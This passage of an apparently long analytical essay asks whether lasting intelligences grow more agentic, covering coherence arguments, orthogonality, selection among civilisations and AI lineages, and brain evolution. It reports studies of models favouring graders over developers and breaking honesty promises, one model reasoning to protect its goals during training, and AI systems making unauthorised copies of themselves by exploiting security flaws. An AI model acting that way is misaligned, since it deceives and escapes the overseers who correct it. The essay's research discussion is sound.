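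A system that keeps losing money this way has a reason to repair its preferences, and so do the people who built it. Systems that are somewhat goal-directed may therefore become more so over time, which AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?* lists among the reasons to expect goal-directed AI. The supposed end point is an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total.

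Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences fit that description exactly when they meet four conditions. They must be complete, so that for any two gambles the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They must be transitive, which rules out the cycle above. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change which the agent prefers. And if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble that yields either A or C must be better than B, and another must be worse. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that nothing in this theorem concerns losing money. Money-pump arguments link breaking a condition to losing something, but they need assumptions of their own, and Gustafsson's arguments for the last three conditions all assume completeness.

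Completeness is easy to doubt. Thornley imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it may still have no preference, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

A careless agent with such a gap can still lose money. It could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but together they leave it a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After trading away the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This rule blocks every money pump used to argue for completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long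 as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from the last one.

Under the rule, every option an agent turns down rules out some later choices, so an agent that lasts a very long time commits itself to more and more of a ranking, and its behaviour drifts toward completeness. But the ranking depends on the order in which the offers arrived, so two agents that start out identical can both become more consistent and still want different things. If one gave up the egg and a dollar for the album, it will refuse to swap the album for the egg, while if the other gave up the album and a dollar for the egg, it will refuse the opposite swap.

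Another philosopher, Adam Bales, doubts that advanced AI would avoid money pumps. Harris explains in a summary of Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that a system gains nothing from immunity to trades nobody will ever offer it, and that full immunity takes an intractable amount of computation. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though they often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three directors rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so the board has the same preferences as the system that lost $30, although each director is consistent. Animals also tend to choose more consistently than humans. If that pattern holds more widely, greater intelligence could make a mind less consistent.

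Bales's last objection is the strongest against the claim about agency. An observer can describe any system as maximising expected utility by assigning a high value to the outcome it brought about and zero to all the others. Even a rock maximises expected utility if the observer assigns a high value to its lying still. Consistency therefore doesn't require planning, and a lineage could avoid every sure loss for a billion years by doing almost nothing.

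### Tools, agents and creatures

In 2016 the writer Gwern made a more practical argument, that people will build agents because agents are more useful. A tool AI gives advice and leaves the action to a person, which slows the work. If a model needs one minute for each step of a hundred-step task and a person needs ten minutes to approve each step, the job takes more than eighteen hours instead of less than two. An agent can also become better at thinking, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. A company or army that insists on tools will fall behind rivals that use agents.

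Unlike money pumps, this gives a reason for drift, but only when there are rivals and tasks have many steps. If a task comes down to a single high-stakes decision, human review is worth a ten-minute delay.

Evolution has repeatedly produced agency, though seldom in a pure form. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) observe that many different animals show some agency, which suggests that something favours it. But to predict what most animals will do, we need to know their instincts, habits and limitations as well as their goals. Their tentative explanation is that acting more coherently requires more information processing, and the benefits often don't justify it.

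In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Drexler argues that people expect AI to behave like a creature because every intelligence they have met evolved. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that fails to keep itself alive passes nothing on, so survival underlies everything else an animal does. AI developers instead select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently and data that lead to useful behaviour. None of this selection rewards a system for preserving itself. A single application may also consist of dozens of models that run for one job and then stop, with no lasting self to preserve.

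Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which breeders made more useful but less fit for life in the wild. He accepts that language models learn goal-directed behaviour from human writing, and that developers could deliberately build agents with survival goals. But he thinks that behaviour learned by imitation depends on context and is easier to change than a basic drive. He also describes how very large projects could be carried out without relying on one autonomous agent, however intelligent the models involved. Some models draft plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and further models carry out tasks with limited authority and resources.

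Drexler says his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some don't. That is reasonable for an engineer deciding what to build. But the claim about lasting intelligences concerns which designs will still be around after a million years. A safe design that works today may lose out to others, or its owners may abandon it.

The comparison with domestic animals also leaves out what happens when the breeders go away. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs, and once people stopped breeding them, they had to survive on their own. Drexler rightly calls reproduction and continuity optional for AI, but they are optional only while someone else copies and maintains the machines. If a machine lineage outlived its builders and its members varied in how well they kept themselves going, selection would begin to favour the traits Drexler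 finds missing today. His argument is therefore much stronger for the coming decades than for the postbiological civilisations Dick had in mind.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning offers some early evidence about whether selection for good performance can produce a goal nobody intended. During this training, a grader, often automated, scores the model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

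*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learned that the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and that another party, such as the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Any difference in how the copies then behaved showed whose preferences had more influence on the model. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party a model had been trained to please.

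They then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On average across 14 evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did on neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The balance between the other parties changed much less. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing its task. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%.

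Training had made the model more like an agent in one respect. It kept track of what a particular party wanted and adjusted its behaviour accordingly, in situations as different as choosing quotation marks and keeping promises. The trend varied between evaluations, though, and the method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The difference would matter once the grading stopped, because only the second model would still have something to pursue.

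Reward-seeking may grow because more diverse reinforcement learning makes it more likely, a hypothesis that the toy model in *Physics of RL* supports. Even if a model very rarely reasons about reward at first, enough diversity can make such reasoning dominant by the end of training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) likewise predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

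A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts out a thousand times more likely to solve a task by a habit specific to that task than by the general method of working out what the grader wants. Both work equally well, and each round of training on a task multiplies the weights of that task's habit and the general method by 1.1. After a hundred rounds on one task, the habit is still a thousand times more likely. If the developers instead divide the rounds evenly among ten tasks, each habit gets ten rounds of reinforcement and the general method gets a hundred. The general method gains on each habit by a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, and ends up about five times as likely as the habit on each task.

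A long-lived intelligence would also face varied circumstances, so the same process might favour whatever general strategy helped in most of them. In training, that strategy can be pleasing the grader, because there is always a grader. Outside training, it might be learning and thinking well. The o3 results do not settle whether a strategy that is useful everywhere would also become a final goal.

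### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, on which possible agents can fall anywhere. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that consulting them would cripple the agent.

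Armstrong's main argument is about what would follow if the thesis were false. There would have to be some goal that no highly capable system could have. A society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to build a system with that goal would fail, even if it faced destruction otherwise. No training method or evolutionary pressure could produce one. A society strongly motivated to pursue the goal itself would also have to fail. Armstrong finds all this extraordinarily hard to believe, and it is, at least for a goal like making paperclips.

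But Armstrong says that his thesis is about which agents can exist. It doesn't imply that an agent's goals will stay the same as it becomes more intelligent, or that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely to arise.

The philosopher Nick Land, whose writings inspired the April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that goals and intelligence are linked. Omohundro and Bostrom treated self-preservation, resources and better thinking as means to other ends. Land thinks these means become ends themselves, because nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones. He considers intelligence the most important of them, and expects a mind devoted to improving itself to outcompete one that serves some outside goal.

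Land also argues from reflection, imagining that Gandhi is offered a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi can only trust intelligence to work out what is worth wanting or refuse to think further. But Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first study how such changes affect people's values. Even if he took the pill, he might do so to become better at ending violence, and then intelligence would still be a means.

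The claim about nature has a similar gap. Evolution turned means into ends with sugar, sex, status and the love of children as well as with curiosity. If exaggerated means are the only source of final values, we should expect those values to vary widely. Land needs competition to eliminate nearly all of them, and much of his case therefore depends on a prediction about which values would survive it.

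Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis lies between Land's view and orthogonality. Taylor agrees with Land that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. An agent has to express its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, which learning can change. For example, someone who wants to please a river spirit might study hydrology and stop believing in the spirit. They might then protect the river, continue the ceremonies or drop the goal, and what they learned doesn't settle which. On Taylor's view, greater intelligence tends to change values, but different minds need not end up with the same ones.

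Dealing with other agents could change goals too. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might rewrite its own utility function to make its promises and threats more credible or to resist blackmail. This would work only if others could observe at least part of the function. For instance, an agent known to value revenge for its own sake may be safer from attack than one that would calculate whether revenge was worthwhile. In a highly competitive environment, such AIs might converge on nearly the same utility function. But the function's main advantage would be its effect on other agents, so this outcome differs from Land's, although competition drives both.

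### The price of a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* develops Land's prediction in more detail. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible and that a superintelligence need not be kind, but questions how likely such a maximiser is. Among agents that compete and improve themselves, the author expects an advantage for those whose goals directly involve intelligence, keeping options open and understanding the world better.

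A narrow goal is supposedly a disadvantage because it takes effort to keep. A paperclip maximiser has to learn enough science and strategy to beat everyone else while preserving its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It must keep paperclips as its final goal even after realising that this goal was an accident of training. It must also refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that spend no effort on maintaining a narrow goal.

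The obvious reply is that the maximiser can value intelligence as a means. It can do research and gather resources for as long as it has rivals, and make its paperclips later. The essay concedes this, but answers that selection also tests whether an agent's motives survive reflection and surprise. A badly built agent may fail that test, but a well-built one would see that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. It could also avoid most of the translation work by waiting to decide what counts as a paperclip until it was ready to make some. An agent that valued intelligence would have to decide what counts as more intelligence, which is harder to define than a paperclip, and it could not postpone that decision so easily.

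The size of the burden matters, and the essay doesn't estimate it. Suppose a narrow goal slows an agent's growth by one part in a million compared with a rival's. The rival would have to double a million times before it was twice as large as the agent. But a rival that started as a single atom would use up the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after only 266 doublings. If the goal slowed growth by a tenth instead, the rival would by then be a hundred million times larger than the agent. The argument therefore works only if the burden is heavy or the contest continues long after the resources run out.

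Humanity is the author's main example of goals that broadened as intelligence grew. An urge to explore the next valley became a wish to map the early universe, and a desire for status helped produce rockets and abstract mathematics. These cases are evidence that a goal need not stay as literal as it began. They are weaker evidence that goals converge on intelligence, since few people treat becoming more intelligent as the purpose of their lives, and many who could get more education or training choose to spend their time on something else.

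A reader commented on the essay that ants flourish because they are well adapted to their surroundings. The reader suggested that huge numbers of simple, varied software agents might likewise outcompete a few very intelligent ones, because software agents could copy themselves using few resources and adopt useful mechanisms from one another far more easily than animals can. The author replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the long-term future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

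The reply works better for ants than for bacteria. Humans have drastically changed bacteria's environment with antibiotics, and resistant strains have spread anyway. The reply also narrows the original claim. If simple agents can last indefinitely as long as they don't compete for control of the future, then lasting doesn't require intelligence, and the prediction applies only to agents that do compete. Even among those agents, selection favours whatever helps them hold their position or spread, and intelligence is only one of the traits that might help.

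The author calls the possibility of lock-in "the real crux". An agent with a narrow goal might defeat all its rivals early, become a singleton and end the competition. The author answers that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't predict, all of which take intelligence. But this shows only that a singleton would have reason to stay intelligent, which it could do while its goal was still to make paperclips.

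Unusually for this debate, the author lists observations that would count against the essay:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary inherited goals without drifting toward a general pursuit of more options.
- Agents that aim for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
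- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle parochial goals in humans or AIs.
- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can act.

The evidence on the first two is early and mixed. The later o3 snapshots had moved from what their developers intended toward a more general strategy, which fits the essay's prediction that goals broaden. But they did whatever the grader wanted and showed no sign of preferring intelligence. GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training, by contrast, seemed aimed at protecting goals. If more capable models reliably protected their goals, even arbitrary ones such as making paperclips, that would be the second observation on the list.

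Researchers could test the third with existing models by giving two groups of otherwise identical agents the same resources in a complex simulated economy. They would tell one group to value intelligence for its own sake and the other to make as many paperclips as possible by a distant deadline. The essay predicts that the first group will tend to win. Equal results would suggest that intelligence is just as useful to an agent that wants it only as a means.

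## Competition and selection among intelligences

A population can come to grow faster even if none of its members wants it to. Suppose thousands of settlements have spread from one civilisation, and a few have customs that happen to make them found new settlements slightly more often. If the new settlements keep those customs, a rising share of all settlements will have them, even if no one plans or notices the change. This doesn't require minds to come to value intelligence for its own sake, as Land predicts they will.

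*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must tend to resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. These conditions do not require genes, so they can hold for firms, ideas, software or civilisations.

### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose a population contains two types, and one grows faster than the other by a rate s per year. If the faster type starts with a share p₀ of the total, its share after t years is

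p(t) = p₀e^(st) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^(st)).

If the faster type starts at one part in a million of the total and grows 0.1% a year faster (s = 0.001), it has only about 0.015% of the total after 5,000 years and about 2% after 10,000. It reaches half after about 13,800 years and 99.8% by year 20,000.

The growth rate that both types share drops out of the equation, so the faster type takes over even in a shrinking population. The population's average growth rate climbs from the slower type's rate to the faster one's. It rises by s²p(1 − p) a year, which is the variance of growth rates within the population. The rise is fastest when the two types are equally common, and it stops when only one remains. Selection then has no further effect until a new variant appears.

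An advantage also has to last long enough for the type that has it to spread. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology now changes too quickly for the institutions best suited to one level of it to spread everywhere before the next level arrives. If a technological era lasts 200 years, a type of institution that starts as one in a million has to grow about 7% a year faster than its rivals to make up half the total before the era ends. Selection among institutions may therefore be weak today but become much stronger if technology levels off.

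Imperfect inheritance weakens selection further. If the faster type has an advantage of s a year, and a fraction u of it lapses into the slower type's habits each year, its share settles at 1 − u/s. With an advantage of 0.1% a year, the share settles at 80% if one in 5,000 lapses each year, and the type disappears if more than one in 1,000 does.

A population growing at a fixed percentage soon runs out of matter. Once a region is full, a faster-growing type can gain only where a slower one dies back or gives up territory. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A type can lose its resources and die out, or it can keep all of them while its share of a growing total falls towards zero. A civilisation that could always defend its territory would face only a falling share, though Bostrom doubts that a less efficient type could hold off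 its rivals forever.

### Colonists at the leading edge

In empty territory, a faster type can gain without displacing anyone. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread between "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, builds up resources and launches more seeds, most of which perish in flight. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, because it would be very hard to enforce property rights against colonists who travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson assumes that technology no longer changes and that colonists' values vary or change enough for selection to work on them.

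A colony can launch a few seeds early or wait and launch many. Its seeds can fly farther or faster, but then fewer survive. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the trip, it founds N/A new colonies on average. If each seed travels a distance x and the time from one landing to the next is T, the colonists advance at a speed of x/T. The colonists at the front are those with the highest x/T among all strategies that keep N/A at 1 or more.

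At a stable leading edge, N/A is exactly 1. If it were higher, some colonists could pull ahead by giving up surplus seeds to leave sooner or fly farther. For example, a lineage that waits 1,000 years at each oasis and then flies ten light-years in a century covers about 9,100 light-years in a million years. One that waits only 500 years covers about 16,700. The second lineage can make fewer seeds, but it needs only one to survive.

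Such high losses make tough seeds extremely valuable. If the risk per light-year is constant, doubling a seed's toughness raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million, and doubling it again raises the chance to one in a thousand. A colony would do equally well with a trillion plain seeds, a million twice as tough, or a thousand four times as tough.

After enough generations, the leading edge of Hanson's colonists contains only descendants of those who acted as if they wanted to be first, whether or not the original colonists shared that wish. Those at the edge use up whatever supports rapid growth and hurry on, and those who fall behind try to catch up. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

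Ten years later, Hanson (2008) qualified that picture in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He argued that the race selects only weakly against colonists who leave a few people behind at an oasis. Those few could fill the surrounding region after the wave had passed, and they could keep it because an established oasis is much easier to defend than to conquer. Their way of life would depend on somewhat arbitrary details of which frontier colonists had left anyone behind and why. Most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, so we could infer little about the typical colony from even fierce selection at the frontier.

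Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. The model applies only if colonists' personalities vary and stay stable across generations, and if there are enough generations for the differences to add up. A strong central government could prevent the race by holding all colonists to one standard personality, but it would have to act before they moved too far away to control.

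### How much slowness matters

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler extends Hanson's argument to values in general. Agents who value spreading for its own sake will tend to expand more than agents who worry about polluting space, so the largest civilisations should tend to have "grabby" values, meaning values that favour expansion. This selection can happen within a civilisation, as its grabbier members gain control of more resources, or between civilisations, as the grabbier ones claim more territory. Buhler expects selection within civilisations to be much stronger unless a civilisation locks in its values early.

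If two civilisations never meet, one that expands 1% more slowly fills only about 3% less volume in the same time. If they do meet, the slower one's final territory depends on how far apart they started. Suppose two groups start expanding at the same moment, D light-years apart, and one is slower by a small fraction ε. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the faster group eventually encloses the slower one in a sphere about D/ε light-years across. A 1% difference therefore confines the slower of two factions that start ten light-years apart to a sphere 1,000 light-years across, a small part of one galaxy. For civilisations that start 100 million light-years apart, the sphere is ten billion light-years across.

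Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that the difference in speed could be far smaller than 1%, which Buhler considers a good reason to expect weaker selection. Shulman imagined a race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, and Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives once they have claimed their territory. Until then, their probes need only carry some extra instructions, which might add a billionth to the data on board. Data would be a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman suggested a speed penalty of perhaps one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year while the Locusts travelled ten billion light-years.

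Cosmic expansion would end the race about a thousand times too early for that penalty to matter. In an endless universe, if the two groups started ten light-years apart, the Locusts would eventually enclose the Eudaimonians in a sphere ten trillion light-years across. But expansion carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow, and only those within some billions of light-years are reachable.

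Selection would also act over few generations if each voyage covered a great distance. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single trip. If that is wrong, one star system could send probes directly to distant galaxies, and a lineage might reach the edge of the accessible universe within a few generations.

Shulman's argument works best for values that can be acted on later. A reader of Buhler's essay imagined a civilisation that could complete its technology only by covering half its planets with computer chips, which its values forbade. That civilisation could not postpone acting on its values until after the race. The same would be true of agents who object to suffering, if rapid progress required creating software that suffers. How strongly selection works against such values depends on whether the same technology can be reached another way. Another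 reader noted that with good enough engines, mildly and extremely grabby civilisations would all travel at close to the speed of light, leaving little difference between them.

Selection may also have very little variation to act on among advanced colonists. Bostrom expects error-correcting codes to make copying mistakes negligible, and a digital mind could check a copy of itself before running it. If every probe has the same values and strategy, growth rates don't vary and the average rate stays the same. But Bostrom notes that minds can also change through learning, enhancement or the recombination of their parts, in ways nobody predicted. And if the original population includes a few members intent on multiplying, selection can favour them without any mutation.

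### Whether selection favours capability

Hanson's frontier colonists are extremely fit, but they don't become more capable from one generation to the next. Hanson assumes that their technology has stopped improving, and the race leads them to give up whatever doesn't help with the next launch. Selection could raise capability in this model only by favouring better uses of existing technology, and that would end once the colonists had found the fastest strategy.

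In Bostrom's scenarios, society as a whole becomes more capable while the things people value disappear. The first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with uploads, which are digital copies of human minds. They discover that specialised modules they can rent do arithmetic more efficiently than they do. They then rent modules for language, and later for running their lives. Uploads who insist on doing things for themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

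In Bostrom's second scenario the workers may remain conscious, but they do nothing except repetitive work. Humour, love and games disappear because they no longer help anyone to reproduce. Bostrom argues that these activities might not survive even as displays of quality, as the peacock's tail has. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need to do, and an auditor could verify a mind's abilities with fewer resources than a display would need to advertise them.

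In these scenarios, fitness diverges more clearly from value than from capability. Bostrom deliberately sets aside cases in which evolution erodes complexity. Each upload that outsources its functions gives up most of its abilities, but the resulting network of modules can do more than the original uploads could. Whether intelligence has grown therefore depends on whether one counts the individual or the network.

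Selection can also remove an ability from a whole population. Suppose a certain kind of disaster kills half the members of any lineage that lacks the means to survive it, and that having those means slows a lineage's growth by 0.2% a year. If the disaster strikes every 1,000 years, the ratio of unprotected to protected members grows about 7.4-fold between disasters. Each disaster halves the ratio, which still leaves it about 3.7 times as high as it was 1,000 years earlier. Protection spreads only if disasters come more often than about once every 350 years.

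If the disaster kills everyone who is unprotected but comes only once in 100,000 years, the protected lineages will almost certainly be gone when it arrives, because they will have shrunk relative to the others by a factor of about 10⁸⁷. A planner who knew about the disaster would have kept the protection, but selection acts only on differences that have already affected growth. Selection for faster copying can therefore reduce both capability and the chance of survival. In test-tube experiments, it has led RNA molecules to lose parts they no longer needed.

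### Escaping the competition

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming, in which competition raised capability in a way few people would have chosen. Farmland fed more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die. Early farmers had poorer diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their societies were better at taking and holding territory.

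Assadi calls a future of this kind, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, an evolutionary future. He describes three conditions that could prevent one:

- A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
- Strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a central authority. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves.
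- A strong advantage for defence could let people ignore their competitors. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands were safe from farmers because of the sea.

If only these three conditions could stop the competition, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three fail. If each condition has an even chance of being met, given that the ones before it have failed, that probability is at least 12.5%. For it to fall below 1%, each condition would need about a 79% chance, assuming the three chances are equal. The calculation leaves out extinction and AI takeover. It also treats a world government as a lasting solution, although Assadi warns that one that dissolved after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the future.

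Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution. A smaller power that protected valuable but unproductive ways of life would lose ground to rivals that didn't. This argument is less convincing if defence is easy, because a power that nobody can invade can survive being overtaken. Bostrom allows that even where attack is easy, less efficient agents might survive by joining a winning alliance whose members could bind themselves permanently, though he regards such an alliance as a kind of singleton. Agents protected from competition in any of these ways are no longer under its pressure to keep growing.

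### AI systems as an evolving population

Hendrycks argues that AI systems are likely to meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Companies and armies want different systems, so the systems vary. Developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before, so new systems resemble old ones. People also copy some systems more than others. An AI generation could last minutes instead of decades, which would allow millions of generations within a human lifetime.

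Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to favour selfish ones, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options and will usually do better, so others will copy it. Hendrycks also notes that a system can spread merely by appearing useful. Competition between AI products therefore raises capability only to the extent that buyers can distinguish real capability from a good imitation.

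The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied by comparing AI development to domestication, as Drexler also does. As long as people decide which systems to copy, they can select for obedience as well as usefulness. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AI would be dangerous if it "went feral" and began to reproduce and compete without human control.

The dispute resumed in 2026, when three researchers warned that "evolvable AI" could begin a new major transition in evolution, and Boudry answered that they had "overstated" how close the danger was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders must judge a complex system by its behaviour and may never see its rare failures. For example, if a fault appears once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of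 finding it, but a billion uses will produce it about a thousand times.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and exploited security flaws in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve. The experiments show that current systems can reproduce without a breeder, but to evolve, a wild population would also need differences that later copies inherit and competition over many generations.

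Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking separately whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, and whether it can alter them. They would also check for anything that rewards some variants over others, and for access to outside resources such as cloud computers. One recent agent rewrites its own prompts, skills and memory as it works. That gives it variation and a kind of inheritance, but there is no selection among agents unless several versions of it compete.

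Even without open competition, faults can build up from one system to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a 2026 paper, describes how a local failure can become a lasting one when AI systems retain what they learn and help build the systems that replace them. A developer who tests only the newest system may miss a decline over many small updates.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) showed that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation. The models did so inside a controlled environment that ran, trained and sampled from them, much as a host cell supplies the machinery for a virus. The paper notes that a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving. If most copying errors are harmful, selection will favour more accurate copying, which may remove the variation that selection depends on. In a stable environment, a lineage of exact copies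 could last indefinitely without becoming more capable. Hendrycks expects more varied populations to do better where conditions keep changing, so a lineage of exact copies would be safest where it had no varied rivals.

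## What biological evolution shows

Natural selection has acted on life for at least 3.5 billion years, longer than any other optimisation process that people can study. If lasting lineages tend to become more capable, the history of life is the best place to look for evidence. Life began with nothing more capable than single cells, and the most capable organisms alive today, such as crows, chimpanzees and humans, can do far more. But that increase could have happened even if evolution had no bias toward capability.

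### The drunkard's walk

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the evolution of complexity to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. Each step is as likely to take him toward the wall as away from it, but he can't walk through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter. In Gould's account, the wall is the least complexity an organism can have and still survive. Life began close to that wall, so lineages that changed at random had much more room to gain complexity than to lose it.

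In a simple model of this effect, 1,000 lineages start with a capability score of 0, the lowest possible. At every step, each lineage moves up or down by 1 with equal chance, except that a lineage at 0 stays there when it would have moved down. After one step, about half the lineages are at 0 and half at 1, so the average is about 0.5. After two steps, about half are at 0, a quarter at 1 and a quarter at 2, so the average is about 0.75. The rises and falls of lineages above 0 tend to cancel out, so each step raises the average by about half the share of lineages at 0.

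| Steps | Average score | Highest score among 1,000 lineages | Lineages at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | about 33 | about 80 |
| 400 | 15.5 | about 67 | about 40 |
| 10,000 | 79 | about 340 | about 8 |

The average and the maximum roughly double each time the number of steps quadruples, and both keep rising indefinitely. But the lineage that has reached 33 is as likely to move to 32 next as to 34. This is a passive trend, a rise that comes from random change away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, most lineages are more likely to increase than decrease. If each step had a 55% chance of going up, the average would pass 100 within 1,000 steps, and all 1,000 lineages would usually have left the floor, whereas with equal chances about 25 would still be there.

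### Telling a push from a drift

The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed ways to tell driven trends from passive ones. The simplest is to look at the minimum, which rises in a driven trend and stays near the lower limit in a passive one. By this test, the rise in complexity across all of life looks passive, since organisms as simple as bacteria are still everywhere.

Another test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how many increased in complexity and how many decreased. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introductory article, explains that the ancestor must start well above the floor, because the descendants of a very simple organism will probably be more complex than it was whether the trend is passive or driven. McShea's subclade test also avoids the floor, by taking a smaller group of related species from the complex end of the range. This group should spread about equally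 in both directions if the trend is passive, and should be lopsided in the same way as the larger group if the trend is driven.

The answers depend on the trait and the group. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* applied these tests to a group of photosynthetic bacteria and found a driven trend. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* examined the backbones of mammals and their extinct forerunners, and rejected both a random walk and a steady long-term push. Backbone complexity instead shifted from one level to another at particular points in the group's history.

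Whether a trend is passive or driven can also depend on the scale. A trend across all life may be passive even though the trend in every group within it is driven, as long as some groups are driven up and others down. A group's average can rise without any lineage in it changing, because species with larger values split more often or die out less. *Approaches to Macroevolution* points out that McShea's "driven trend" leaves out that kind of sorting.

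### Which brains grew

Fossils preserve no record of intelligence, but a skull shows how large the brain was. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so biologists usually compare an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. For about a century, they plotted expected brain size against body size as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) found from 4,679 animal species that the line is a curve, which flattens as bodies get larger. A sperm whale's brain, for example, weighs about 7.8 kilograms, while the straight line predicts about 12 and the curve about 7. Studies based on the straight line could therefore mistake an effect of body size for a difference in brain evolution.

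In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024), the same three researchers, Venditti, Baker and Barton, had already used a curve to test an old rule that mammals' brains tend to grow relative to their bodies. They estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the family tree of 1,504 mammal species, then added up the changes on the path to each living species. If increases and decreases were equally common, species whose ancestors had changed a lot would not, on average, have larger brains than species whose ancestors had changed little.

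Across mammals as a whole, lineages that changed more tended to have larger brains, but this trend came entirely from primates, carnivores and rodents. The rise was strongest in primates, where it lasted for more than 55 million years and brain mass increased on over 80% of the branches of their evolutionary tree. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals.

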